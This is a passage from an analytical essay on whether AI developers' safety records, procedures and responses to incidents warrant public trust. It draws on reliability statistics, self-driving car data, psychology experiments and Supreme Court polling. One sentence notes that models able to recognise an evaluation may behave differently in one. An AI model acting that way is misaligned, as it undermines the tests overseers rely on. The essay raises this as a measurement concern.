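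With few trials the approximation overstates the limit, so Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to more than 30. A developer that counts model releases might have only ten. The exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives about 26 percent, so ten releases without a catastrophe do not rule out a one-in-four chance of catastrophe at the next. That figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is pessimistic and can mislead people who use it to compare risks. A company with 100 days without a catastrophe has a limit of 3 percent a day, and a company with 1,000 has a limit of 0.3 percent. The newer company's limit is higher because people know less about it, not because it is ten times as dangerous.

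### A careful developer and a careless one

The rule of three concerns a rate, but people deciding whom to trust usually want to know what kind of company they are dealing with. Bayes' theorem suits that purpose better because it gives how far evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form, the odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

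Suppose a developer is either careful, with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, or careless, with a 2 percent chance, and an outsider thinks the two equally likely. These numbers are invented, but anyone choosing a developer would want to detect a twentyfold difference in risk.

| What the outsider sees | Chance of this if careful | Chance of this if careless | Probability of "careless" afterwards |
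|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| Five years without a catastrophe | 99.5% | 90.4% | 48% |
| A catastrophe in the first year | 0.1% | 2% | 95% |
| Three lesser incidents in three months | 22% | 0.017% | 0.08% |

Five clean years hardly change the outsider's estimate. A careful developer has a 99.5 percent chance of five clean years (0.999⁵), and a careless one has a 90.4 percent chance (0.98⁵). The probability that the developer is careless is therefore 0.904/(0.904 + 0.995), or about 48 percent. The outsider would need to see about 153 clean years for that probability to fall to 5 percent.

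One catastrophe, however, is twenty times as likely from a careless developer, so it raises the probability that the developer is careless to about 95 percent. People tend to react more strongly to bad news than to good, and for rare harms this is justified. But the informative event is the one everybody wanted to avoid, so a record of this kind is a poor basis for trust beforehand and is mainly useful afterwards for deciding whom to stop trusting.

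The result also depends on the outsider's starting belief. Someone who had good grounds to think the developer careful, and put the probability of "careless" at only 5 percent, would raise it to about 51 percent after the catastrophe. Someone who began at 50 percent would be nearly certain that the developer was careless, and both would be reasoning correctly from the same event. The grounds for the favourable starting belief would have to come from something other than the record of catastrophes, such as inspections or how the company handled smaller errors.

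A track record can prove more about frequent harms. Suppose that a careful developer has on average one lesser incident a month, a careless one has five, and the incidents occur independently. Over three months, the expected totals are 3 and 15. If exactly 3 occur, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, gives a probability of about 22 percent for the careful developer and about 0.017 percent for the careless one. The evidence favours "careful" by about 1,300 to 1. Three months with three lesser incidents are therefore much stronger evidence of care than the five years without a catastrophe, which barely distinguished the two kinds of developer.

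That conclusion holds only if developers report their incidents honestly. A careless developer that disclosed only one incident in five would publish one a month on average, and its record would look the same as the careful developer's. The 1,300 to 1 figure would then reflect only how much the outsider trusts the company's reports.

The calculation also applies only to the kind of harm counted. A developer may be good at stopping its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice but bad at protecting its model weights from spies. Lesser incidents are evidence about catastrophes only to the extent that the two share causes. An engineer who found that both kinds of failure came from, say, a habit of approving rushed releases would have good reason to extrapolate from one to the other, but without such a finding, extrapolating is a guess.

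### Proving very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, with the software that flies planes and shuts down nuclear reactors. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give it only even odds of running for the same time again without failing. More generally, for this observer, the chance that a program survives a further *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

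Applied to a developer with four years free of catastrophe, the formula gives a one in five chance of a catastrophe in the fifth. Most people would find that far too high, but they would be relying on something besides the record, such as an opinion about what current models can do. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about software. Engineers who want a program that will typically run a million hours before failing, but are willing to test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe before the test begins that it meets that target.

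The requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 planes flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure. But it is impractical to show by testing that a system meets the requirement. In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long engineers would have to test a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights before they could expect to see a failure. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

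Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military-style command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving many that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A company's fix for the cause of an incident is therefore some reassurance, but the only way to be confident that the repair made nothing worse is to run the repaired system for a long time.

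Because millions of people use AI models at once, evidence about everyday harms builds up faster than it does for flight computers. Companies can also run enormous numbers of automated tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt then became whether the tests resemble real use and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They concluded that their basic message still held. This doubt is greater for models that can recognise an evaluation and behave differently in one.

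Self-driving cars are a good example of how such a problem resolves in practice. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive somewhat under 300 million miles without a death just to show that it was no worse. At the time no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and Paddock thought that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions, as Automotive Fleet reported.

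Ten years later Waymo reports 271 million driverless miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. This is the company's own comparison, but IIHS reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million of those miles, finding 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The record is now good evidence about injuries, but deaths are much rarer, and 271 million miles is only about enough to start drawing conclusions about them.

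None of this refutes Kalra and Paddock, who argued that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. It didn't, and most of the miles came afterwards, from carrying passengers on public roads, so the public bore the risk while the record grew. A track record cannot justify the risk taken to build it, so the best a company can do is expose few people at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which allows a little operation at the start and more as safe operation accumulates. This works for crashes because an early failure harms a few people and the company learns from it. If the first failure could kill thousands, there may be no way to start small.

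### From old models to new ones

The most serious objection to the premise that the future will resemble the past is that an AI developer's next model may be able to do things no earlier model could. Waymo's cars, by contrast, drive much as they did last year.

Suppose that for five years a developer's models were too weak to help anyone design a pathogen, but its new model can. Those five years without that harm are not evidence that the developer can prevent it, because its earlier models could not have contributed to it.

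For harms that older models could have caused, their safety record is some evidence about a new model, but much weaker evidence than a record of the new model itself. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated safely through autumn and winter and now has to operate in spring and summer. It assumes 90 percent confidence that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, and 80 percent confidence at the outset that the car would fail in fewer than one in 10,000 driving situations. On those assumptions, 1,000 situations without failure in the old season are worth about as much as 120 in the new one. Each additional stretch of winter driving adds less, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is more dangerous, and more winter driving provides no evidence about that.

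In that example, the weather and traffic changed but the car and its software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention retraining a model as another change that puts old evidence in doubt, but they leave changes to the system itself for future work. A new frontier model is a changed system, and it usually meets new uses too. Because it was built to be more capable than its predecessor, it would also be hard to claim 90 percent confidence that it is no more dangerous. The figure of 120 is therefore probably generous for AI, though no one can say what the right number is.

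Engineers in older industries changed only a part or two of a trusted design at a time, and kept each version in service long enough to build a record before the next change. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that arguments from older systems have a long history for mechanical products but run into difficulties with software. Littlewood and Strigini had already identified one difficulty, which is that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so nobody can tell how much of the old record applies to the new program. Frontier developers could make the method work better by releasing smaller improvements and waiting longer between them, but competition pushes them the other way.

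Trust could rest on the company rather than the model, since its staff, habits and testing methods carry over to new models. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a version of this argument. Suppose that a development method has produced *n* products, all as safe as required, and that an observer started with no opinion about the method. The observer should then expect the next product to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes this is 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance of failure. They considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that every project is equally hard. It also assumes that the five earlier products are known to have been safe enough, and a few years without a catastrophe do not establish that.

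Companies also change. Key staff leave, investors expect returns, and a rule that was easy to follow when the models were weak may later require a company to give up its lead. Even a perfect record of keeping promises is weak evidence about whether a developer would keep them if doing so required a much larger sacrifice than before.

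## What experiments show about procedures, outcomes and bad news

Statistics can show how much a safety record proves, but people may trust a company more or less than the statistics warrant. Psychologists and political scientists have studied what raises or lowers trust, usually by describing a decision or a piece of news to people and measuring their reactions. These studies were about schools, employers, town councils and nuclear plants, so their findings apply to AI developers only by analogy.

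### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known defender of the view that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the authority made it fairly. He surveyed people about their dealings with the police and the courts, and later surveyed employees about their bosses. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) describes a telephone survey of 340 employees in which the fairness of a supervisor's decision-making mattered most among those whose supervisor seldom decided in their favour.

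This research began in 1975, when John Thibaut and Laurens Walker distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence before a decision, from decision control, a say in the decision itself. Other researchers later proposed that people judge a procedure fair if the authority applies it consistently, keeps its own interests out of it, uses accurate information, allows corrections, represents everyone concerned and behaves ethically. People also care about getting an explanation and being treated with respect. Most of these criteria match elements of process legitimacy, but none requires an outside body with the power to stop the decision-maker.

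People may care about fair procedures out of self-interest, accepting a loss today because they expect a fair procedure to serve them well over many decisions. This explanation fits employees and taxpayers better than people exposed to a rare catastrophe, who cannot count on doing better next time. Tyler and Allan Lind proposed instead that fair treatment shows people that the authority regards them as respected members of the group. This could apply to an AI developer's users, though perhaps less to people who have never dealt with the company.

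Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 independent samples and found that a fair procedure makes the most difference when the outcome is bad. In an experiment by Jerald Greenberg, 102 undergraduates did clerical work for pay and then had a chance to steal money. Those who were both paid and treated unfairly stole the most. The pattern also appeared among laid-off workers, employees under a pay freeze, smokers facing a workplace ban and people who had taken a dispute to arbitration, and in samples from the United States, Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

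If AI developers fit this pattern, fair procedures would protect trust best just after an incident, when a company most needs it. But the review does not establish how large the effect is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different reactions. Their main table lists only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, and a footnote describes several that found none or the opposite. Some of the listed studies also provide only weak support. In one study of 79 workers disciplined by their supervisors, only 5 of 18 possible interactions were statistically significant.

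### When the pattern changes

The pattern reverses when people judge themselves instead of the authority. Someone who loses a promotion to the boss's nephew can blame the boss, but someone who loses it in a fair competition has to consider whether the other candidate was better. In *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002) asked 276 police officers to recall a recent encounter with a fellow officer. Officers who had got a better outcome reported higher self-esteem, but only if the colleague had treated them fairly. Procedure and outcome together accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in self-esteem. The finding has little bearing on whether the public trusts a developer, but it is a reason not to judge an appeals process by how the losers feel about themselves afterwards.

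A second exception matters more for AI companies. Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in decision-making authorities dictates the form of the interactive relationship*, found across three studies that the usual pattern held when people already trusted the authority. These people reacted especially badly only when the procedure was unfair and the outcome was bad. People who distrusted the authority reacted especially well only when both the procedure was fair and the outcome was good. Bianchi and colleagues' explanation is that people keep their expectations of the authority unless both the procedure and the outcome contradict them.

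Few people really trust the AI industry, so the second pattern may be the relevant one. In that case, a developer that handles its first serious incident very fairly would get less credit than Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests, because the outcome was still bad. Fair procedures would do more to preserve trust a company had already earned than to create trust after a failure.

### The procedure and the preferred outcome

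Tyler's claim is about how fair people *think* a procedure is. A government or company can choose only the procedure, and people may judge it fairer when they like the result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) tested this in 28 experiments in Sweden, reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*.

Nineteen of them used short written scenarios, or vignettes. In the first, adults at Gothenburg's central station said whether they wanted to ban religious symbols in local schools. They then read that either expert administrators or citizens in a referendum had decided for or against a ban, and rated how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The researchers varied the procedure and the result independently, and could tell from the first answer which participants had got the outcome they wanted.

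The other nine were field experiments in high schools. The researchers gave each class an average of about 290 dollars to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The classes discussed the choice and then decided by a randomly assigned procedure. Some held a fair vote, for example, while others had to vote again because the experimenter favoured the side that had lost.

Esaiasson and colleagues traced four causal paths, and the first experiment gave these estimates:

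| Path | Cause and effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The actual procedure changes how fair people think the process was | 0.285 |
| B | Thinking the process fair makes people more willing to accept the decision | 0.378 |
| C | Getting the preferred outcome makes people think the process fairer | 0.196 |
| D | Getting the preferred outcome directly makes people more willing to accept the decision | 0.323 |

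On a scale from 0 to 1, holding a referendum instead of leaving the matter to experts raised acceptance by 0.097, and getting the preferred result raised it by 0.397. The procedure affected acceptance mainly through paths A and B (0.285 × 0.378, or about 0.108), with a small direct effect of −0.011. The preferred result had an indirect effect through paths C and B (0.196 × 0.378, or 0.074) and a larger direct effect through path D (about 0.323).

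Esaiasson and colleagues summarise the experiments by saying that the preferred outcome had about twice the effect of the actual procedure, but their detailed results suggest a wider gap. The preferred outcome had a significant total effect in all 27 main experiments, and the procedure in only seven. A simple average of the 27 estimates is about 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The last experiment used a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a live political controversy over whether towns should be able to ban begging. The outcome's effect there was 0.416, and the procedure's was 0.024 and not statistically significant.

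These results also explain why earlier research seemed to favour procedure. In all 27 experiments, people who thought the process fair were more willing to accept the decision, as Tyler claimed. But in 25 of them, people also thought the process fairer when they got the outcome they wanted. Esaiasson and colleagues looked through 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 that varied the actual procedure, of which three measured acceptance of the decision. When a survey finds that people who accept a decision also think the process fair, the reason may therefore be that they liked the outcome. Similarly, if people who enjoy a chatbot tell pollsters that its developer makes decisions responsibly, that may be partly because they enjoy the chatbot.

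These experiments don't support basing trust on track record, because a good outcome in them meant one the person preferred, not a safe one. A customer who wants a new AI model gets a favourable outcome when the developer releases it, even if the release is reckless, while someone who wants AI development to pause gets an unfavourable one, even if the release never harms anybody. Participants also learned at once whether they had won, whereas a safety record accumulates over years. The experiments do suggest that a developer could keep its customers' goodwill by giving them what they want, whether or not its procedures or safety record are any good.

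The experiments also compared procedures that most people would consider decent, such as referendums, elected councils and expert agencies, which are all normal in a democracy. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude only that an authority that already uses decent procedures has little to gain by improving them. The repeated vote was the most blatant abuse they tested. The fairer version raised acceptance by 0.135, more than any other procedure in the classroom experiments, but the outcome had a larger effect, at 0.249. No participant had to accept a decision from an authority that, like Developer A, answers to no one.

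### Accepting a decision and supporting the authority

Accepting a particular decision is different from supporting whoever made it. Magalhães and Abril's *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support* adapted the Swedish design for an online survey of 939 Portuguese voters, but measured satisfaction with the local authority and willingness to vote for the mayor. Respondents imagined a mayor choosing between restoring the town's heritage and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The scenarios varied whether the mayor held a meeting where citizens could speak or decided behind closed doors, consulted independent experts or only party colleagues, and published the documents beforehand or released them only later and on request.

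In this study, procedure affected satisfaction more than outcome did. Being able to speak at a meeting had a total effect on satisfaction of 0.42, against 0.20 for getting the preferred project. Consulting independent experts had an effect of 0.37, against 0.19 for the preferred project, and publishing the documents had an effect of 0.48, against 0.20. The results for voting were similar. In earlier research, Brockner and Wiesenfeld had reported a similar division, in which outcomes mattered more for satisfaction with a decision's results and procedures mattered more for people's view of the institution.

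Trust in an AI developer has to cover decisions the developer has not yet made, so it is closer to support for an authority than to acceptance of one decision. The Portuguese results are therefore probably the better guide, but the design made procedure likely to count for more. Both projects were worthwhile, so nobody lost much, whereas the mayor's behaviour ranged from exemplary to dubious. The Swedish researchers mostly did the reverse, using contested outcomes and procedures that differed only moderately. How much procedure counts compared with outcome depends partly on how widely the researchers vary each.

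Outcomes may also matter more when people care strongly about an issue. Esaiasson and colleagues describe survey experiments by Earle and Michael Siegrist in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. If so, a fair hearing might reconcile people to a developer's decision about a chatbot's tone but not to one they believe endangers their children.

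### Good and bad news about a nuclear plant

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) studied news about an organisation rather than decisions by an authority. He proposed that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which researchers call the asymmetry principle. Slovic and colleagues gave 103 students 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant, some good, such as careful training of employees, and some bad, such as poor record keeping. The students rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust, with 7 as the largest change.

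Bad news affected trust more than good news did. However, Slovic reported only the share of students who gave each item the most extreme ratings, so the results did not show whether the milder ratings followed the same pattern.

Eiser and White (2006) reanalysed the same ratings in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, using all the answers, not just the extreme ones. The average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07, so the asymmetry did not depend on the extreme answers.

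Eiser and White's chart ranks items from the most trust-building to the most damaging. The students gave limited credit for a clean record and judged a controlled accident less harshly than dishonesty. The top item is that a local board had the authority to close the plant, which is the most direct experimental support for the kind of power that Developer B's independent body has. Five years without problems ranks 14th of the 26 good items, behind an on-site government inspector, public access to records and even public tours. One year without problems ranks 23rd. Among the 19 bad items, a serious accident that the staff brought under control was the second least damaging. Falsified records were the most damaging, and covering up a problem and lying to the government also ranked near the bottom.

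Their view of clean years was reasonable, since an accident gives more information than a quiet day. But much of the asymmetry may come from what people already think of nuclear power. Eiser and White described a study in which they attributed the same 12 events to either a nuclear company or a pharmaceutical company. Bad news weighed more for the nuclear company, but good news weighed more for the pharmaceutical company, which participants already viewed less negatively. They found a similar reversal with food additives. Bad news about colourings had more effect than good news, but only among people who already disliked them. For vitamins, good news tended to have more effect.

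Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. But many Britons were already suspicious of the technology, so the result could reflect either a general tendency to give bad news more weight or a readiness to believe what they already suspected. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, also found results consistent with the asymmetry in a survey experiment with 393 student nurses. The nurses had more trust in those who managed workplace risks when those people communicated openly about the risks, which suggests that telling people about dangers need not destroy trust.

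People's attitudes also largely persisted after a real disaster. Eiser and colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown, both to an existing plant about 16 kilometres away and to building new ones, but the shift was modest, and people's earlier views still largely predicted their later ones. The survey measured attitudes to nuclear power, not trust in any company, and Chernobyl was in another country. An accident at the local plant might have had a much larger effect.

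One incident at an AI developer may therefore deepen distrust among its critics and hardly affect its admirers. Average trust across the public could then look stable while the two groups moved apart. The average could also mislead a company that starts with many admirers, since a majority that forgives the first incident may not forgive later ones.

Eiser and White also noticed that some of Slovic's items described single events and others general policies. Good policies raised trust by 3.64 points on average and good events by 2.50, while bad events lowered it by 5.10 and bad policies by 4.35. In a small second study designed to test the difference, with ratings up to 3, good policies raised trust by 1.69 and good events by 0.83. Bad policies lowered it by 1.68, so in that study the asymmetry between good and bad news disappeared for policies.

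People may find a policy more informative than one good result because a policy covers many future occasions. This favours procedures over track record for *building* trust, since a rule that outside inspectors must approve each release is a policy, whereas a release without an incident is only one good result. But participants had no reason to doubt that the plant followed the policies they read about. People who have seen companies abandon or ignore their own policies would have reason to doubt that a company follows them, and a broken policy is itself a bad event. News that someone had falsified records damaged trust so much partly because record keeping is supposed to be the safeguard.

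### Competence failures and integrity failures

Falsifying records is an integrity failure, meaning harm caused by dishonesty or a broken promise. A competence failure is harm caused by a lack of skill or care. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why integrity failures are harder to repair.

People believe that a skilled person sometimes performs badly but that an unskilled person can hardly ever perform well at something difficult. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill but one failure as weak evidence against it. They judge honesty differently because they believe that honest people do not cheat, while dishonest people often behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching. They therefore treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty, and later honest acts do little to change that judgment.

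If thieves copy a developer's model weights because its security was poor, the company can recover some trust by hiring better engineers and then withstanding attacks that would have defeated the old system. If the company had instead concealed a failed safety test, publishing the results of its next ten tests would restore much less trust, because a dishonest company under suspicion would publish them too. Only conduct that a dishonest company would avoid, such as disclosing damaging information that nobody else could have discovered, would be good evidence that it had changed.

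Kim and colleagues tested how an accused person should respond. In their first study, 200 students watched a filmed interview with an applicant for a senior accounting job. The interviewer mentioned a report that the applicant had filed a client's tax return incorrectly in a previous job. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in another she had done it on purpose. The applicant either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The students rated her and said whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her.

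An apology generally worked better than a denial after a competence failure, and a denial worked better after an integrity failure. Someone who apologizes admits guilt but promises to improve. People believe the promise when the problem is skill, but when the problem is honesty, the admission is so damaging that the promise hardly helps. The pattern appeared in the students' ratings of the job candidate's integrity, whether they would hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

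In the second study, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. On average, a denial did more damage than an apology if she was found guilty, and the reverse was true if she was found innocent. The difference between competence and integrity failures persisted. On most measures, the students penalised an applicant found guilty of deliberate misconduct hardly any more for lying about it than for confessing at once.

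This finding is awkward for anyone who hopes the public will reward candour, since a company that has broken a promise may lose less trust by denying it, even if the truth might come out. Fuoli et al. point out that the experiments conflict with the usual advice in crisis communication that an apology is the best way to restore a company's image. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* tested six responses by organisations that had let their customers down and found apology and denial the most effective, so the findings apply to some extent to companies. But the accountant faced only one interview and one ruling, while a large developer faces leaks, lawsuits and former employees, each of which may expose the denial again. The public may also come to expect denials and stop believing them.

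Trust did not recover completely in any case. In a pilot study with 71 other students, an unproven allegation lowered trust in the applicant on every measure. Students who also heard her response trusted her more than the pilot group did after the allegation, but generally less than the pilot group did before it. The comparison is only approximate because the groups were made up of different people. It suggests that words alone repair only part of the damage, and that the rest requires something else, such as a change in behaviour or in who controls it.

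The tax return was the same in both versions, and only the explanation differed. Many AI incidents also have more than one possible explanation. A developer that released a model with a dangerous flaw may have missed the flaw, or may have known about it and released the model to beat a competitor. The public would react very differently to the two explanations, and the company has an interest in people believing the first. Finding out which is true requires access to internal documents, so an incident's effect on trust depends partly on whether an independent body has that access.

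### Students, invented scenarios and stated intentions

Most of these results come from students. The studies by Slovic and by Kim and colleagues used only students, and most participants in the Swedish experiments were aged 16 to 19. Students have less experience of institutions than older adults, and the people who judged the accountant had no money or safety at stake. The evidence on procedure and outcome is broader because it includes real layoffs and disputes, Swedish classes with real money to spend, and an experiment with 1,001 adults that agreed with the others. The evidence on trust repair is narrower, and Kim and colleagues studied people meeting a stranger, which is not how most people encounter a famous company.

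The trust people report also differs from the trust they show in their behaviour. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, asked 152 students to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as rock climbing and working in a mine. Each student got advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation, one much more accurate than the other. During training, students saw the correct answer after each estimate. The researchers then compared how much students said they trusted each adviser with how closely their later estimates followed its advice. On a scale where 0.5 means equal trust, the more accurate adviser scored about 0.56 for reported trust and 0.6 for trust shown in the estimates.

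Past accuracy thus affected what students did a little more than what they said, so surveys may understate how much people respond to a good record. But the students learned the truth within seconds, 16 times in a row, and the public gets no such feedback about catastrophic risk. Students also trusted an adviser more if it shared their values, whether or not it was accurate. This supports the distinction between relational trust and confidence. The model that Earle helped develop also allows for shared values to make people more lenient about poor accuracy, but Twyman and colleagues found no sign of this.

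The experiments also measured reactions only within minutes or hours, so they are weak evidence about whether trust recovers over years. None of them combined the two things that matter most for choosing between Developers A and B, outside oversight and a bad outcome. Slovic's students liked the idea of a local board that could close the plant, but nobody asked them how they would feel if the plant had an accident after the board decided to keep it open. They might have blamed the board as well as the managers, or trusted it to find out what went wrong.

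## Courts: trust after an unpopular ruling

Experiments measure reactions within hours, but pollsters have followed opinion of the US Supreme Court through decades of real decisions. Courts are the clearest case of an institution that has to earn trust through its process, because hardly anyone can measure whether a constitutional ruling was right, and the losing side tends to think it was wrong. A patient, by contrast, can usually tell whether an operation worked. The Court has no army or budget to enforce its rulings, so it depends on people being willing to obey decisions they dislike. Three justices wrote in 1992 that the Court's power lies in its legitimacy (Williams and Christiani, *Are You Talking to Me?*, 2023).

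### Specific and diffuse support

In the 1960s the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support for an institution. Specific support is approval of how it is doing its job, and rises and falls with the news. Diffuse support is loyalty to the institution itself, which can survive many disliked decisions. Someone who thinks the Court decided last year's cases badly, but who would oppose any attempt to abolish it, gives it little specific support but plenty of diffuse support. Political scientists describe diffuse support as a "reservoir of goodwill" that people build up from childhood and that an institution draws on when it makes an unpopular decision.

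The political scientist James Gibson measured diffuse support in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (2024) by asking people about three proposals: doing away with the Court if it made many decisions that most people disliked, removing judges who consistently rule against the majority, and making the Court less independent. Rejecting a proposal counts as supporting the Court on that question. The measure is strict, because people who believe on principle that judges should answer to voters will score low even if they have never objected to a ruling. This affects the level of support more than changes in it. Ordinary approval polls, which ask how the Court is handling its job, measure specific support.

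### Judicial symbols or agreement with rulings

Gibson and Gregory Caldeira explain the Court's loyal following with positivity theory, an idea Gibson and two colleagues summed up in 1998 as "to know courts is to love them". The theory holds that people learn when young that courts are fair. As adults, they see the robes, the grand building and the legal language whenever a case is in the news, and these symbols remind them that a court differs from a legislature. So when people hear about a ruling they dislike, they are also reminded of reasons to accept it.

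Positivity theory predicts that unpopular rulings do little lasting harm, and for years this seemed true. *Bush v. Gore* settled the 2000 presidential election in favour of George W. Bush. Approval of the Court was 62 percent shortly before the election, 59 percent the following January and 62 percent again in June, according to Gallup (2026), the polling company. But approval could have risen among Republicans and fallen equally among Democrats, leaving the average steady. The theory also explains only why trust lasts, not whether a court deserves it, since a biased court can have the same robes and other symbols as a fair one.

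Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston proposed a rival account in 2013, which Gibson summarises in a later article. In their account, people notice a ruling, decide whether they like it, and revise their idea of where the Court stands politically. They then become more or less loyal to the Court depending on how far that is from their own position. If they are right, the Court has little lasting goodwill to draw on, and each ruling gains it supporters among the winners and loses it supporters among the losers.

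Before 2020, it was hard to tell the two accounts apart using national averages. Gibson told WashU (2022), his university's news service, that liberals had won nearly half of the Court's cases, so nearly everyone had a reason to stay loyal. Even a public that judged the Court purely by results would have looked fairly content.

Both accounts may be partly right. Williams and Christiani describe research in which the public thought the Court less political than Congress but more political than a traffic court. In their own experiment, people read a justice's assurances that the Court is above politics, and the researchers varied the justice. The assurances generally worked better when reader and justice had similar politics, so exposure to judicial dignity was not enough by itself. The heads of AI companies, who also give many interviews about their good intentions, might likewise reassure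 mainly the people who already agree with them.

### The Dobbs ruling

In June 2022 the Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the federal constitutional right to abortion after almost half a century. Gibson surveyed Americans the next month and found that 62 percent disapproved of the ruling. The share who supported doing away with the Court had risen by 7 points to 19 percent. Gibson then compared how many people had rejected none of the three proposals in each of five surveys:

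| Survey | People who gave no answer supporting the Court |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022, just after *Dobbs* | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

Gibson called the fall "a sizable dent", perhaps an unprecedented one. Another long-running survey found a similar drop, with the share of Americans who had a great deal of confidence in the Court falling from 26 percent in 2021 to 18 percent in 2022, the lowest in at least 50 years (Los Angeles Times, *Trust in Supreme Court fell to lowest point in 50 years*, 2023).

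*Dobbs* may not account for all of the decline, because some people may have lost trust in the Court earlier, for other reasons. Gibson had no survey between March 2021 and July 2022, and approval of the Court dropped sharply in that period. In polls by Marquette Law School (2022), approval fell from 60 percent in July 2021 to 49 percent that September, months before anyone outside the Court knew how it would rule on abortion. Approval rose to 54 percent by March 2022, then fell to 44 percent in May, after someone leaked a draft of the opinion, and to 38 percent in July.

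Gibson offered several explanations for the damage. Abortion is a moral issue on which people find it hard to compromise, and heavy coverage meant that almost everyone had heard of the ruling. The ruling was also one more defeat for liberals, who had rarely won since the Court moved to the right in 2020. Gibson said the problem is sustained losing rather than losing by itself.

Other items on the list concern how the Court reached its decision. The majority overturned an established precedent, and some of its justices seemed to contradict what they had said at their confirmation hearings. To critics this looked like a failure of integrity, which people are least willing to forgive. These complaints, unlike dislike of the result, give even someone with no view on abortion a reason to trust the Court less.

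### Whether the loss lasted

Two political scientists, Jeffery Mondak and Shannon Smithey, suggested in 1997 that support for the Court recovers after a shock because people who believe in democracy and the rule of law also want to believe in the institution that represents those values. Gibson's February 2023 survey, with 919 people in the main analysis, tested whether support had recovered after *Dobbs*.

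By 2023, support for the Supreme Court had recovered little, if at all. The share of people who gave no supportive answer had fallen only from 45.0 to 40.7 percent, and overall support was statistically no different from July 2022 and still clearly lower than in 2020. But people's opinions of *Dobbs* now predicted their support less well. A statistical model that included views of the ruling, politics and personal background accounted for 40 percent of the variation in support between people in 2022, but only 26 percent in 2023.

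Gibson explains this combination by proposing that people keep something like a running tally. A ruling they hate lowers their general opinion of the Court, and that opinion stays lower after they forget the ruling. If AI incidents work the same way, a developer cannot assume that people have forgiven an incident just because they have stopped talking about it.

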